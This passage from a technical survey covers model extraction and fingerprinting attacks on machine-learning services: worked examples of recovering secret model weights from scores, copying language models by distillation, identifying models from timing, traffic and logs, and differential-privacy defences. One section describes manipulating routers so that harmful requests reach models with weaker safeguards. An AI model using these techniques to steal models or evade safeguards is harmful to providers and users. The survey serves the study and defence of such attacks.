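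The query budget depends on how fast the provider can train new pools. If there are $K$ pools in reserve, each answer takes time $T_q$ and each new pool takes time $T_n$ to make, the budget $Q$ must satisfy $K \cdot Q \cdot T_q > T_n$, or the reserve runs out. With one pool in reserve, a tenth of a second per answer and an hour of training, the provider cannot replace the pool more often than every 36,000 queries. According to NIST, an attack that uses only the service's answers typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries, so it would finish long before the pool changed. On CIFAR-10, most of what it found would still work after the change.

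## How answers, timing and logs give the hidden model away

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much each answer reveals. A label such as "approved" reveals little, a rounded score more, a full score more still, and a page of generated text can reveal the most. Someone who never sees the answer can still learn from how long it took, the encrypted packets that carried it, or its entry in a log or bill.

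### Labels

Suppose a lender uses a scoring service that looks at an applicant's income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in some convenient unit. The model is a logistic regression, which computes the probability of repayment as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

and approves the applicant if $p$ is above one half. The numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are secret. The provider has two such models. Model A has $w_1=2$, $w_2=-1$ and $b=-1$, and model B has $w_1=1$, $w_2=-2$ and $b=0.5$. For now, only A answers.

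If the service returns only labels, a copier can search for the point where the label changes. Holding debt at 1, the copier tries an income halfway between one that is rejected and one that is approved, then repeats this on the half where the label changes. If the range starts as 0 to 4, twelve queries narrow it to about a thousandth of a unit, around an income of 1. The same search at another level of debt gives a second point. The line through both points separates approvals from rejections, so the copier can now predict every decision. The copier still doesn't know the scores, because doubling all three secret numbers would change the scores without moving the line.

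If a router picks model A or B at random for each query, the labels reveal this only where the models disagree. At a debt of 1, A approves incomes above 1 and B approves incomes above 1.5. An applicant with an income of 1.2 is therefore approved on some tries and rejected on others. The answers vary only for incomes between 1 and 1.5, so the ends of that range show where the two models' boundaries lie.

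### Full and rounded scores

A score gives away much more, because it turns into a linear equation. The log-odds of a score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equals $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$.

| Income, debt | Score from A | Log-odds from A | Score from B | Log-odds from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | 0.8176 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1192 | −2 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
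| 2, 1 | 0.8808 | 2 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |

With A answering alone, the first three rows give

$$b=-1,\qquad w_1+b=1,\qquad w_2+b=-2,$$

so $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$. Three answers have given the copier the whole model. (An explanation that lists how much each feature contributed to the score could give the weights away even sooner.)

Tramèr and colleagues copied models this way in 2016, when Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned high-precision scores. A logistic regression with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to find them. The two-class models they copied needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. A copier could send these queries in one batch, and at Google's prices the copy would cost less than ten cents. Neural networks needed more queries because their equations are not linear. For one with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed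 with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

A copied model can also expose the original's training data. In another test, the same researchers used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model well enough to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training set. Reconstructing the faces by querying the service directly, without a copy, would have taken about 800,000 queries.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. With two decimals, the three answers from A become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12, and the same equations give $w_1=1.99$, $w_2=-1.00$ and $b=-0.99$. With one decimal, the estimates are less accurate, at 1.69, −1.35 and −0.85. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack on multi-class logistic regressions. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack using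 only labels.

Rounding did more to protect decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. The attack identified each branch by the score it produced, and rounding gives different branches the same score. For most of the classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimal places already made the attack much less effective.

Without scores, copying a two-class model exactly took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with full scores. Matching 99% of its decisions took 827. Multi-class models took 26,000 on average, and neural networks took 108,200 for a copy that agreed on 99.2% of test inputs. Withholding scores therefore makes copying harder, but at Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, even 108,200 queries cost about $11.

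### When two models take turns

If the provider flips a fair coin for each query to choose which model answers, and hides the result, a copier who sends each input once may get −1 from A in the first row and 1.5 from B in the second. The copier may then conclude that $w_1$ is 2.5, a value neither model has.

The copier can solve this by sending each input until two different scores come back, which takes three submissions on average. After the first three inputs, the copier has two scores for each but does not know which scores came from the same model. There are four ways to divide the scores between two models, and each gives a different pair of log-odds for the fourth input: 2 and 0.5, 2.5 and 0, 3 and −0.5, or 3.5 and −1. The service returns scores that correspond to 2 and 0.5, so only the first division fits, and the copier has both models after about 12 queries.

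If the provider had labeled every answer "A" or "B", the copier would have needed each model to answer three different inputs, which takes about eight queries on average. Hiding the names therefore added about four queries. The copier needs somewhat more queries when the models are chosen with uneven probabilities. For example, the perceptron in MTDeep's best mix answers 6% of queries, so the copier has to submit each input about 16 times to get an answer from it.

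If the service uses a keyed hash to send identical inputs to the same model, repeating an input tells the copier nothing new, but the copier can still uncover the hidden model. Of any seven different inputs, at least four must have gone to the same model. Their log-odds fit a single set of weights, which four log-odds from a mixture of the two models almost never do, so the copier can try all 35 groups of four until one fits. Rounding to one decimal place does not hide the switch between models either, because the two models still return different values for each of the first three inputs, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first, 0.7 and 0.8 for the second, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the third.

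Tramèr and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that services which combine the predictions of many models would be harder to copy. This may be true of a service that averages its models' predictions, but it does not apply to one that picks a single model at random for each answer, because a copier can then separate the models.

### Copying a language model from its text

A chatbot's answer contains hundreds of words, and most copying of language models uses only this text. In distillation, a copier collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. This copies the large model's behaviour without revealing its weights. However, *DistillGuard* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which researchers used queries to recover some of the weights of production language models, namely the projection layers, which are a small part of each network.

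A copy can do relatively well at tasks while imitating the original model's answers poorly. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six copying methods. Each method used 1,000 queries to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to copy one with 70 billion. The copies averaged 56% to 61% on six standard tests. One of the best at solving the tasks was the worst at imitating the original's answers, scoring 0.07 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.35 for the best imitator. A competitor who wants a useful product may not care how closely the copy's answers resemble the original's.

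Raising the budget from 100 queries to 10,000 left accuracy about the same for two methods and lowered it for two others. This is weak evidence that large campaigns are pointless, because the result is probably due in part to the small model already being a capable chatbot before any copying.

The same benchmark tested ten defences, and none of them worked against every copying method:

- Two of the three detectors of suspicious queries recognised a method that generates its own follow-up questions, but questions taken from ordinary datasets looked like normal use.
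- Altering the answers to spoil them as training material hurt some methods and barely affected others.
- Hidden signals in the answers, meant to show up later in any copy, often failed to appear there.
- A test of whether one model descends from another did not reliably rank real copies above unrelated models.

Copiers who try to erase hidden signals end up with less accurate copies. When Liu and colleagues translated the protected answers into French and back before training, the copy's accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points.

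Several providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that this does not stop copying, because a useful answer and summary already carry much of the information. They also tested a defence that distorts the answers themselves. Distortion that made the original model 10% to 30% worse held back a small copy at first. After further training by trial and error, the copy caught up with one trained on undistorted answers, while honest customers would have been left with the worse answers permanently.

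Companies report copying on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, the kind of spreading that Khilar describes as a limit on query monitoring. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. Both claims come from the accusers themselves, and Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier allegations against DeepSeek drew a rebuttal.

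Hiding the model's name does little to prevent any of this. A copier who wants a substitute for the whole service needs only its combined behaviour, and can train on the answers without knowing which model gave each one. In the cheque service, all three networks are right on at least 96% of ordinary scans, so nearly every answer would be the same whichever network gave it. If a router sends hard questions to a strong model and easy ones to a cheap model, the copier gets the strong model's answers to the hard questions, where they matter most.

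Hiding which model answered a query hinders only a copier who wants one particular model. If the copier wants the stronger of two models and the service sends half of all queries to the weaker one, half of the answers the copier pays for come from the wrong model. To discard those, the copier has to tell the two models' answers apart.

### Recognising a model by its writing

Fingerprinting means identifying a model from its answers, timing or traffic. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, distinguish two settings. In active fingerprinting, the observer chooses the queries and reads the answers, as any customer can. In passive fingerprinting, the observer sees only what the model produced for someone else's queries. They call fingerprinting "blind" when the observer cannot read the model's output and sees only its effects, such as the requests that an AI agent sends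 to a website.

LLMmap, an active method, sends eight fixed questions to an application and passes the answers to a trained classifier, which names the version of the model. A router that makes a fresh draw for each query would interfere with this. With two equally likely models, the chance that the same one answers all eight questions is below 1%. The observer would then need a method that works on single answers. Pasquini and colleagues describe one that reads only the text of a response and picks the right vendor out of five 97% of the time, largely from the choice of words. Identifying a vendor is easier than identifying a version, so a pool of closely related models would be harder to sort. (Checking a provider's claim to run one declared model calls for a statistical test instead.)

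Their own study covers the blind and passive case. An attacker uses an AI agent to break into computers and hides which model it runs on, and the defender is the observer. The study uses decoy services that appear to hold valuable credentials. Before a decoy releases anything, the agent must state which model it runs on and write a short text, such as a record of the change it wants to make.

If the model name an agent gives passes a basic check, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system counts short sequences in the agent's text, compares the counts with a template for each of 15 candidate models and picks the closest match. Together, these steps identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time. That figure includes agents that gave their real model name, so it overstates how well writing style alone identifies a model. But when the researchers told six models to use a false name, their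 writing still helped to identify them.

The same study identified the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and passes their results to the model. Harnesses differ in how they hide passwords from the model, how long they let a command run and whether they run several tools at once. These differences show up in the requests that reach the decoy, and were enough to pick the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. A model's answers can therefore reveal information about both the model and the software around it, which a provider may also have meant to keep secret.

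### Response time

Response times can help an observer guess which model answered, even if the observer can't see the content. Suppose one cheque-reading network takes 20 milliseconds and another takes 30, while connection delays vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. An observer who guesses the network from a single response time is right about 60% of the time. If the same network answers 25 times in a row, guessing from the average response time is right about 89% of the time. If the service draws a network afresh for each query, the observer can't average in this way, because the response times may come from different networks.

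Language models lose this protection because they usually send text in small pieces as they produce it. An answer of 300 pieces has 299 gaps, all from the same draw. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues measured typical gaps of 19 milliseconds for the fastest of ten models and 52 milliseconds for the slowest (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). They also cite a 2024 finding by Carlini and Nasr that some methods for speeding up language models make the timing depend on the text, so the timing leaks information about the conversation as well as the model.

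A provider could hide the difference in speed by holding back each piece of an answer until the slowest model would have finished it. But customers would then wait as long for the fast model as for the slow one, which would remove one of the reasons for having a fast model.

### Encrypted traffic

Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to ten language models 100 times each and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. They calculated 168 statistics from each exchange, trained a classifier on some of the prompts and tested it on others. The classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 20 candidate models, its accuracy was 92%.

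The most useful statistics describe bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. In a smaller test with one exchange per model and prompt, burst statistics alone gave 94% accuracy, compared with 67% for timing alone and 30% for the total amount and direction of traffic. Each model splits text into pieces in its own way, and the server sends each piece as a separate message, so the pattern of sizes remains visible after encryption. Two models built from the same base network were easy to tell apart because further training had changed how one of them writes.

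These figures are probably close to a best case for the observer. The models ran on a single local server without many other customers, and the observer had a full list of candidates and sample traffic from each. On a busy commercial service, queues and shared hardware would add noise.

The traffic also reveals what the user is doing. An observer who knew the model could tell from the responses alone which of six kinds of task a prompt involved, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, but its detailed results support the lower figure. For teams of AI agents, traffic identified which of ten tasks the team was doing about 85% of the time. Traffic from just one agent identified the task 67% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

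Keeping the model secret protects the user here. An employer, internet provider or anyone else watching the connection doesn't need to know which model answered, and the user doesn't benefit if these observers find out.

Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning lowered the accuracy of model identification from 93% to 70%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, lowered it to between 75% and 89%. Both tests used a classifier trained on the original settings, and an observer who trained one on the new settings might recover much of the lost accuracy. Providers can also pad packets to a common size, send several pieces of text together or add dummy packets. All of these use more bandwidth or slow the service, and Pouryousef and colleagues warn that hiding one feature is not enough, since bursts,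 sizes and timing carry overlapping information. They did not measure how well padding works.

### Logs and bills

Many companies send their requests to language models through a gateway, software that handles accounts, billing and often the choice of model. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveys eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can record which model answered or which one the caller requested, when, and for whom, even if the customer has turned off text logging. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do this by default. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests.

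When a router chooses a model based on a request's content, the model's name in the log reveals something about that content. Chen ran two open routers on real conversations. Each router chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one, and Chen set them so that half of ordinary requests went to the strong one. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often each kind of request reached the strong model than ordinary requests of similar length. Many logs also record length, so matching requests by length shows what the choice of model adds.

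| Kind of request | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | −19 | −17 |
| Self-harm | −19 | −3 |
| Medical | −33 | −15 |
| Sexual | +10 | −5 |
| Violent | +7 | −5 |

The first two rows use only prompts that did not appear in Chen's earlier analysis. Public chat logs contain many repeated prompts, and including the repeats increases RouteLLM's gaps to 32 and 24 points. The 3-point gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

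A single log entry reveals little about whether a request was medical. RouteLLM sent 19% of medical requests to the strong model, against 52% of ordinary requests of similar length. An entry that shows the weak model therefore multiplies the odds that the request was medical by about 1.7, which raises the probability from about 3.3%, the share of all requests that were medical, to roughly 5.4%.

Several entries from one person reveal more about them than a single entry does. Chen compared users who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests with users who never did. After 20 requests, the number of strong-model calls ranked a random user from the first group above a random user from the second 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 54% for request length alone. With a different kind of router, which sends each subject to its own model, the figure was 92%, though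 Chen calls this an upper estimate.

The 71% figure can be reached using only a total that could appear on a bill. On a slightly different set of users, the full list of choices raised the figure only from 72% to 74%. A company therefore hides very little if it keeps the itemised log from its managers but still shows them how often each employee used each model.

The medical results are the least certain. An AI model decided which requests were medical, and only about 70% of those it picked passed a check by another AI model. The 71% result also fell short of the 75% threshold for success that Chen had set in advance. Both routers are open models, and the company behind notdiamond-0001 says it has not actively developed that model for several years, so current commercial routers may leak more or less.

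Accuracy explains little of the gap in how the routers treat medical and other questions. On benchmark questions with known answers, the two routers sent questions on sensitive subjects to the weak model 13 to 42 points more often than questions on other subjects. A perfect router with the same budget, which uses the strong model where it improves accuracy most, had gaps of only 1 to 11 points. RouteLLM was 1.3 points less accurate than random routing with the same budget, so its users would have lost privacy without gaining accuracy.

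### Closing the leak in the log

Chen's most successful defence gives every sensitive subject the same share of strong-model answers as other requests of similar length. Within each group, the requests with the highest router scores still go to the strong model. With accurate subject labels, this removed the gap for medical requests and kept 99% of the router's benefit, as estimated by the router itself. On the benchmark, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points and lowered cost by 2% to 4%. With a cheap subject classifier, it removed only about half of the gap. The provider must also balance each subject separately, because when Chen pooled them, RouteLLM's surplus of strong-model answers for sexual requests partly offset its deficit for harassment, leaving gaps for the individual subjects.

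Even perfect balancing only lowered the 72% for telling users apart to 60%. Stronger protection against this was expensive:

- Replacing half of the router's choices with coin flips lowered it to 69% and lost half of the router's benefit.
- Keeping one model for a whole conversation also gave 69%, and sent more requests to the strong model.
- Keeping one model for each user gave 60% and kept 60% of the benefit, but returning users no longer got a model suited to each question.

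Another defence sends exactly one of every two requests from a user to the strong model. The router chooses freely for the first request in each pair, and the second goes to the other model. After 20 requests, every user has had ten strong-model answers, so the bill reveals nothing about the subject. But the itemised log still shows the router's free choice in each pair. An observer who looked only at those choices was right 73% of the time, almost as often as with the undefended log. The defence kept only 23% of the router's benefit.

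A simpler measure, which Chen recommends to gateway operators, is to keep logs for less time. This limits what a later breach or court order can expose, though it doesn't stop anyone from reading the current log. The bank in the cheque example could still trace errors if the provider gave the stamp naming the model to the user who sent the query and kept it out of records that colleagues and gateway companies can read.

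### Influencing the router

A router that chooses a model based on a query's content also gives people a reason to manipulate that content. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe three possible harms in *RerouteGuard*. An attacker who tampers with other people's queries can send simple ones to an expensive model, which raises costs, or hard ones to a weak model, which lowers the quality of the answers. A malicious user can also try to get a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. All four routers they tested were vulnerable to some degree, most of all to attacks that raise costs.

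Keeping the router secret is not enough, because attackers can carry out some of the attacks in the study without knowing how it works. Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that checks each query against known normal ones before passing it to the router. The filter caught more than 99% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average.

For a large service, the share of normal queries that the filter flags matters more than the share of attacks it catches. If one query in 1,000 is an attack and the filter flags 2.5% of normal queries, only about 4% of the flagged queries are attacks. A provider that rejected every flagged query would mostly be turning away honest customers. Sending flagged queries to the model with the strongest safeguards would still serve those customers, but it would also let attackers raise the provider's costs.

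## Guaranteed limits on what many answers reveal

The attacks described so far needed between a dozen and more than 100,000 queries, and a better attack could lower any of those numbers. Differential privacy, a standard first developed for databases of personal records, sets limits that hold against every attack, including those not yet invented. It limits how much the answers reveal about any one piece of the information used to produce them, such as one person's record. The limit loosens by a known amount with each answer.

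### What epsilon promises

Suppose a lender trains its scoring service on the records of past borrowers, and one of them does not want strangers to find out that she ever took out a loan. Trying to work out whether a particular record was in the training data is called membership inference. Call the lender's dataset $S$, and let $S'$ be the same dataset with her record replaced by someone else's. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, define privacy for such a service in terms of the transcript, the full list of queries and answers. The service is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, every way of choosing the queries and every set $T$ of possible transcripts,

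$$\Pr[\text{transcript in } T \mid S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{transcript in } T \mid S'] + \delta.$$

The attacker may choose each query based on earlier answers. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance, often one in a million or less, for transcripts that violate the ratio bound.

If $\delta$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ limits how much a transcript can change an attacker's belief that a person's record was in the data. The odds can rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 55% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, 73% if it is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. The guarantee is therefore strong when $\varepsilon$ is small, but it offers almost no protection when $\varepsilon$ is much above 5.

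A provider could instead train one model privately and publish it, after which further queries would cause no further privacy loss. But this can take much more data. In one of Dwork and Feldman's examples, the service approves everyone whose score is at least some unknown cutoff. The data needed for one private answer does not depend on the number of possible scores, but when $\delta$ is zero, the data needed to publish a private model grows with the logarithm of that number.

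### Noisy voting

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the best-known way to give private answers, called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). It works as follows:

1. The provider splits the training data into separate parts, with no record in two of them, and trains one model on each part.
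2. For each query, every model votes for a label.
3. The provider adds separate random noise to each label's vote count.
4. It releases only the label with the highest noisy count.

Suppose the lender has 100 models and two labels, "approve" and "reject". The noise is Laplace noise of scale 10, a random number centred on zero with an average size of 10. If the leading label is ahead by $g$ votes and the noise has scale $b$, the chance that the noise reverses the result is

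$$\frac{2 + g/b}{4e^{g/b}}.$$

A 90 to 10 vote flips with probability 0.08%, and a 52 to 48 vote with probability 40%.

Her record went into at most one of the 100 models, so changing it can change at most one vote, which lowers one count by one and raises the other by one. With noise of scale 10, changing a single count by one changes the probability of any noisy result by at most a factor of $e^{0.1}$, so the two changes together change it by at most $e^{0.2}$. Each answer therefore has an epsilon of 0.2, however the models vote and whatever kind of models they are. The same bound applies to replacing a whole model and all the data behind it, since that also changes at most one vote.

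Returning the answer of one randomly chosen model gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the service did this with the 100 models, and 99 of them output "approve". If the last model switched from "approve" to "reject", the chance of a rejection would rise from zero to 1%. No value of epsilon allows a rise from zero, so $\delta$ would have to be 1% for each answer. Over 100 answers, that would add up to 100%, and the guarantee would no longer limit what the answers reveal.

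### How the cost adds up

The simplest way to find the total privacy loss is to add up the losses from each answer. At 0.2 per answer, ten answers add up to 2, so an attacker who starts out 50% sure can still become at most 88% sure. A thousand answers add up to 200, which is practically no limit.

Simple addition assumes that every answer leaks as much as it possibly could and that all the leaks point the same way. In practice some answers make her record look more likely and others less. Allowing for this, Papernot and colleagues give a total for $k$ answers of

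$$\varepsilon = \frac{4k}{b^2} + \frac{2}{b}\sqrt{2k\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

With $b = 10$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the limit for a thousand answers is about 73 instead of 200. For ten answers the formula gives 3.7, so simple addition is better. A finer accounting method from the same paper lowers the limit for a thousand answers to 54, which is still too high to be useful.

The large improvement comes from looking at the votes. If one model switches its vote, a 90 to 10 split becomes 89 to 11, and the chance of the losing label rises from 0.084% to 0.100%, a factor of 1.20, which is close to the permitted $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. But the losing label comes up less than once in a thousand answers. The rest of the time the attacker sees the winning label, whose probability falls only from 99.92% to 99.90%. If all thousand votes were 90 to 10, the paper's method would put the total at about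 2.3.

With a 52 to 48 vote, the same change of one vote moves the losing label's chance from 40% to 45%, so the attacker learns something from either answer. The choice of label is also close to random. An answer is therefore more accurate and less revealing when the models agree.

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) extends this method by having the service refuse to answer when the models disagree. The service first makes a noisy check of whether any label has enough votes. Refusing reduces the privacy lost on queries that the service might well have got wrong. Together with a less spread-out kind of noise, this cut the total epsilon to a quarter or less of its previous value on a task with 150 kinds of character. The lender then needs somebody to decide by hand the applications that the service doesn't answer.

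The total of 2.3 depends on the votes, which depend on the private data, so publishing it would reveal something about that data. The provider has to add noise to the total before disclosing it. In the 2018 paper, this raised the total by less than half.

A provider also needs fewer models when the models tend to agree. Dwork and Feldman compare problems that have a perfect rule to learn with problems that don't. Ignoring constant factors, giving one answer with 1% extra error and an epsilon of 0.1 takes 50 models if a perfect rule exists and 1,000 if it doesn't. Without a perfect rule, good models can disagree on most inputs, and averaging out their disagreement takes many more models.

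### What the guarantee leaves exposed

The guarantee hides the influence of any one model or its data, but not what the 100 models have in common, which is nearly everything a user sees.

PATE relies on this. It uses the noisy votes to train a new model, the student, on images that are not private. In the digit-reading test, 250 models voted with noise of scale 20. The individual models were about 84% accurate, and their noisy vote was 93% accurate. A student trained on 100 of these votes and several thousand unlabelled images reached 98.0%, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on all the private data. The total epsilon was 2.04. (The paper gives an epsilon of 0.05 per vote, but its own theorem gives 0.1.) The provider can publish the student and let people query it without limit, because its answers reveal nothing more about the private data than the votes already did.

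A competitor could train a student in the same way and copy the service's behaviour while the privacy guarantee still holds. This kind of differential privacy therefore does not defend against model extraction.

The noisy vote also fails to hide the vote counts. Wang, Schuster and colleagues (*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, 2022) recovered them by sending the same query many times. If the answer is "reject" in 40% of 1,000 tries, the flip formula gives a lead of about four votes, and the attacker can estimate each count to within about one vote.

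More noise makes the vote count easier to infer from repeated answers. With noise of scale 10, a 90 to 10 vote would produce the losing label about once in 1,000 tries, which hardly narrows down the count. With noise of scale 40, the losing label would appear about 135 times in 1,000, enough to place the count within about four votes.

Vote counts matter because they can reveal information about the person in the query. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using data with all information about education removed. They guessed that a person had a doctorate whenever fewer than 75% of the models agreed. In a test group where half the people had doctorates, three quarters of those guesses were right. People with doctorates made up about 1% of the data, so each model was trained on only a few of them and learned different chance patterns.

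None of this breaks the guarantee, which protects people in the training data but not the person being scored. PATE's accounting did not stop the attack either, because it assigned little privacy loss to the attacker's queries. A provider could store its first answer to each query and repeat it with no further privacy loss. But an attacker could get a fresh answer by changing the input slightly, as with the keyed hash.

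### Noise that follows the disagreement

Splitting the data 100 or 250 ways makes every model worse, so providers may prefer a defence without a guarantee. In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) pass a classifier's scores through a second network that makes them more alike. This lowered membership inference accuracy by up to 15% and classification accuracy by less than 0.4%, but it does not rule out a better attack.

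Differential privacy is poorly suited to neural networks because nobody can compute how much one record could change a network in the worst case. PATE avoids this problem by splitting the data so that each record can affect only one vote, and assuming that the record could change that vote to any answer. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses a different guarantee, based on how much the answers actually vary. The provider prepares many possible training sets, with each record in half of them, and secretly chooses one as the real training set. For each query, the provider computes the answer that each training set would have produced and adds noise in proportion to the spread of those answers. It also tracks what an attacker could have inferred from earlier answers and adjusts the noise accordingly.

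The guarantee limits the mutual information between the answers and the secret choice, a measure of how much one tells about the other. If the total is at most $B$, an attacker who starts at 50% can guess whether a record was used with a success rate of at most about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}$$

when $B$ is small. Zhu and colleagues allowed $2^{-32}$ for each answer. After a million answers, $B$ is about 0.00023 and the limit is 51.08%. Even after a hundred million it would be about 61%. On CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs used to test Morphence, the service still classified 87.8% of images correctly.

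This guarantee is weaker than PATE's, although the figures look far better. Differential privacy holds for every dataset, including one designed by an attacker, while this guarantee holds only on average over the provider's random choice of training set. The provider also has to run every version of the model for each query. As with PATE, the answers are good enough to train a copy of the model. Zhu and colleagues trained a student model on 210,000 of them, and it reached 91.9% accuracy, higher than the service itself.

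Language models use up a privacy budget quickly because every word, or piece of a word, is a separate release. In the usual method, described in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the provider spreads private examples over many parallel prompts and combines the models' predictions for the next piece of text, adding noise. It then adds the chosen piece to every prompt and repeats. If each release used 0.2 of the budget, as in the lender's case, one answer of 300 pieces would use 60 by simple addition.

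Several recent systems try to use less of the privacy budget. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) covers services that look up private documents before answering. Its method uses the documents only when public knowledge is not enough. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) deducts each query's actual privacy loss from the budget instead of the worst-case loss, and shuts the service down when the budget runs out.

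Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) apply Zhu and colleagues' approach to text in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They trained 128 versions of a small add-on to a public model, each on half of the private text, and had them vote on each piece of text. A unanimous vote needs no noise. After a million pieces, the service kept 98% of the improvement that the private text could have given without noise. PMixED, an earlier method based on differential privacy, kept 1% to 3% at a matching level of protection.

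A million pieces is only about 3,300 answers of 300 pieces each, and the test used GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards. Their results also show a limit of the guarantee. They planted a distinctive string in the private text, and at one setting an attacker could not tell whether the version in use had memorised it, but the service still printed the string just as often. A hospital's chatbot could therefore meet this guarantee and still recite a patient's notes.

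### Protecting the random choices themselves

Differential privacy can also protect a service's internal randomness from an adaptive attacker. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, study programs that keep only a short summary of a long data stream, for example to estimate how many different people have visited a website. Such a program makes random choices when it starts. For any stream fixed in advance, nearly all choices give accurate estimates. But an attacker who sees the estimates can gradually learn the program's choices and build a stream on which it fails.

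The obvious defence is to run many copies with different random choices and use each for one answer, so 10,000 answers take 10,000 copies. Hassidim and colleagues instead reuse the copies, all of which process the whole stream. At each step, the program takes a noisy count of the copies that disagree with the last published estimate. If the count is low, it publishes the same estimate again; otherwise it publishes a new one, a noisy median of the copies' estimates.

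An attacker cannot tailor the stream to any one copy's random choices, because the median reveals too little about them. At least four fifths of the copies therefore stay accurate at each step, which keeps their median accurate too.

Only changes of the estimate use up much of the budget. The accounting formula above shows how many copies this takes. When each release costs little, the total grows with the square root of the number of releases. To stay within a fixed total over four times as many changes, the program needs twice as much noise, and so twice as many copies to drown it out. The number of copies therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of changes. (This describes growth, and the constants are large. With those in the proof, 10,000 changes would take at least tens of millions of copies, far more than the simple method.)

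The idea does not carry over directly to a pool of image classifiers. The proof requires most copies to be right on any input chosen without knowledge of the random choices. Adversarial examples that transfer between models break this condition. The images made for MTDeep's convolutional network fooled all three of its networks most of the time, and taking the median of wrong answers does not correct them. The method protects against inputs tailored to particular copies, but not against inputs that are hard for all of them.

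### Accuracy, disclosure and the query budget

The square-root growth benefits the provider. Suppose the lender wants a total epsilon of at most 1, with $\delta$ at one in a million and no assumption about how the votes will fall. The table shows how many answers it can give as it adds models and raises the noise in proportion. In every row, a vote with 90% agreement has a 0.08% chance of flipping.

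| Models voting | Noise scale | Cost of one answer | Answers within a total of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.002 | about 8,400 |

The third row has ten times as many models as the second, which allows a hundred times as many answers. The lender can also give more answers by accepting more mistakes. Doubling the noise in the last row would allow four times as many answers, but a vote with 90% agreement would then flip 2.7% of the time. Switching to a new pool of models, as Morphence does, would not restart the count if the lender trained the new models on the same borrowers.

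*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* shows that, for one kind of hidden component, no defence can do much better than existing ones such as the private median. The component is a linear sketch, a fixed secret matrix that compresses a vector with many entries into $k$ numbers. The service uses those numbers to estimate the vector's length. Existing defences can withstand about $k^2$ queries when the estimate only has to be roughly right. The paper's attack succeeds after about $k^2$ queries, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the service is designed with knowledge of the attack and changes its rule after every answer.

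Each of the attacker's inputs is a signal of known strength plus random noise. A correct answer has to depend on how the sketch mixes the two, so the answers correlate slightly with the noise the attacker added. The attacker sums the noise from a round of queries, weighted by the answers. This sum gives a hint about the direction in which noise looks like signal in the sketch. In the next round, the attacker puts more noise in that direction. Eventually, either the service has made many errors, or it can no longer use the sketch to distinguish a strong signal from a weak one.

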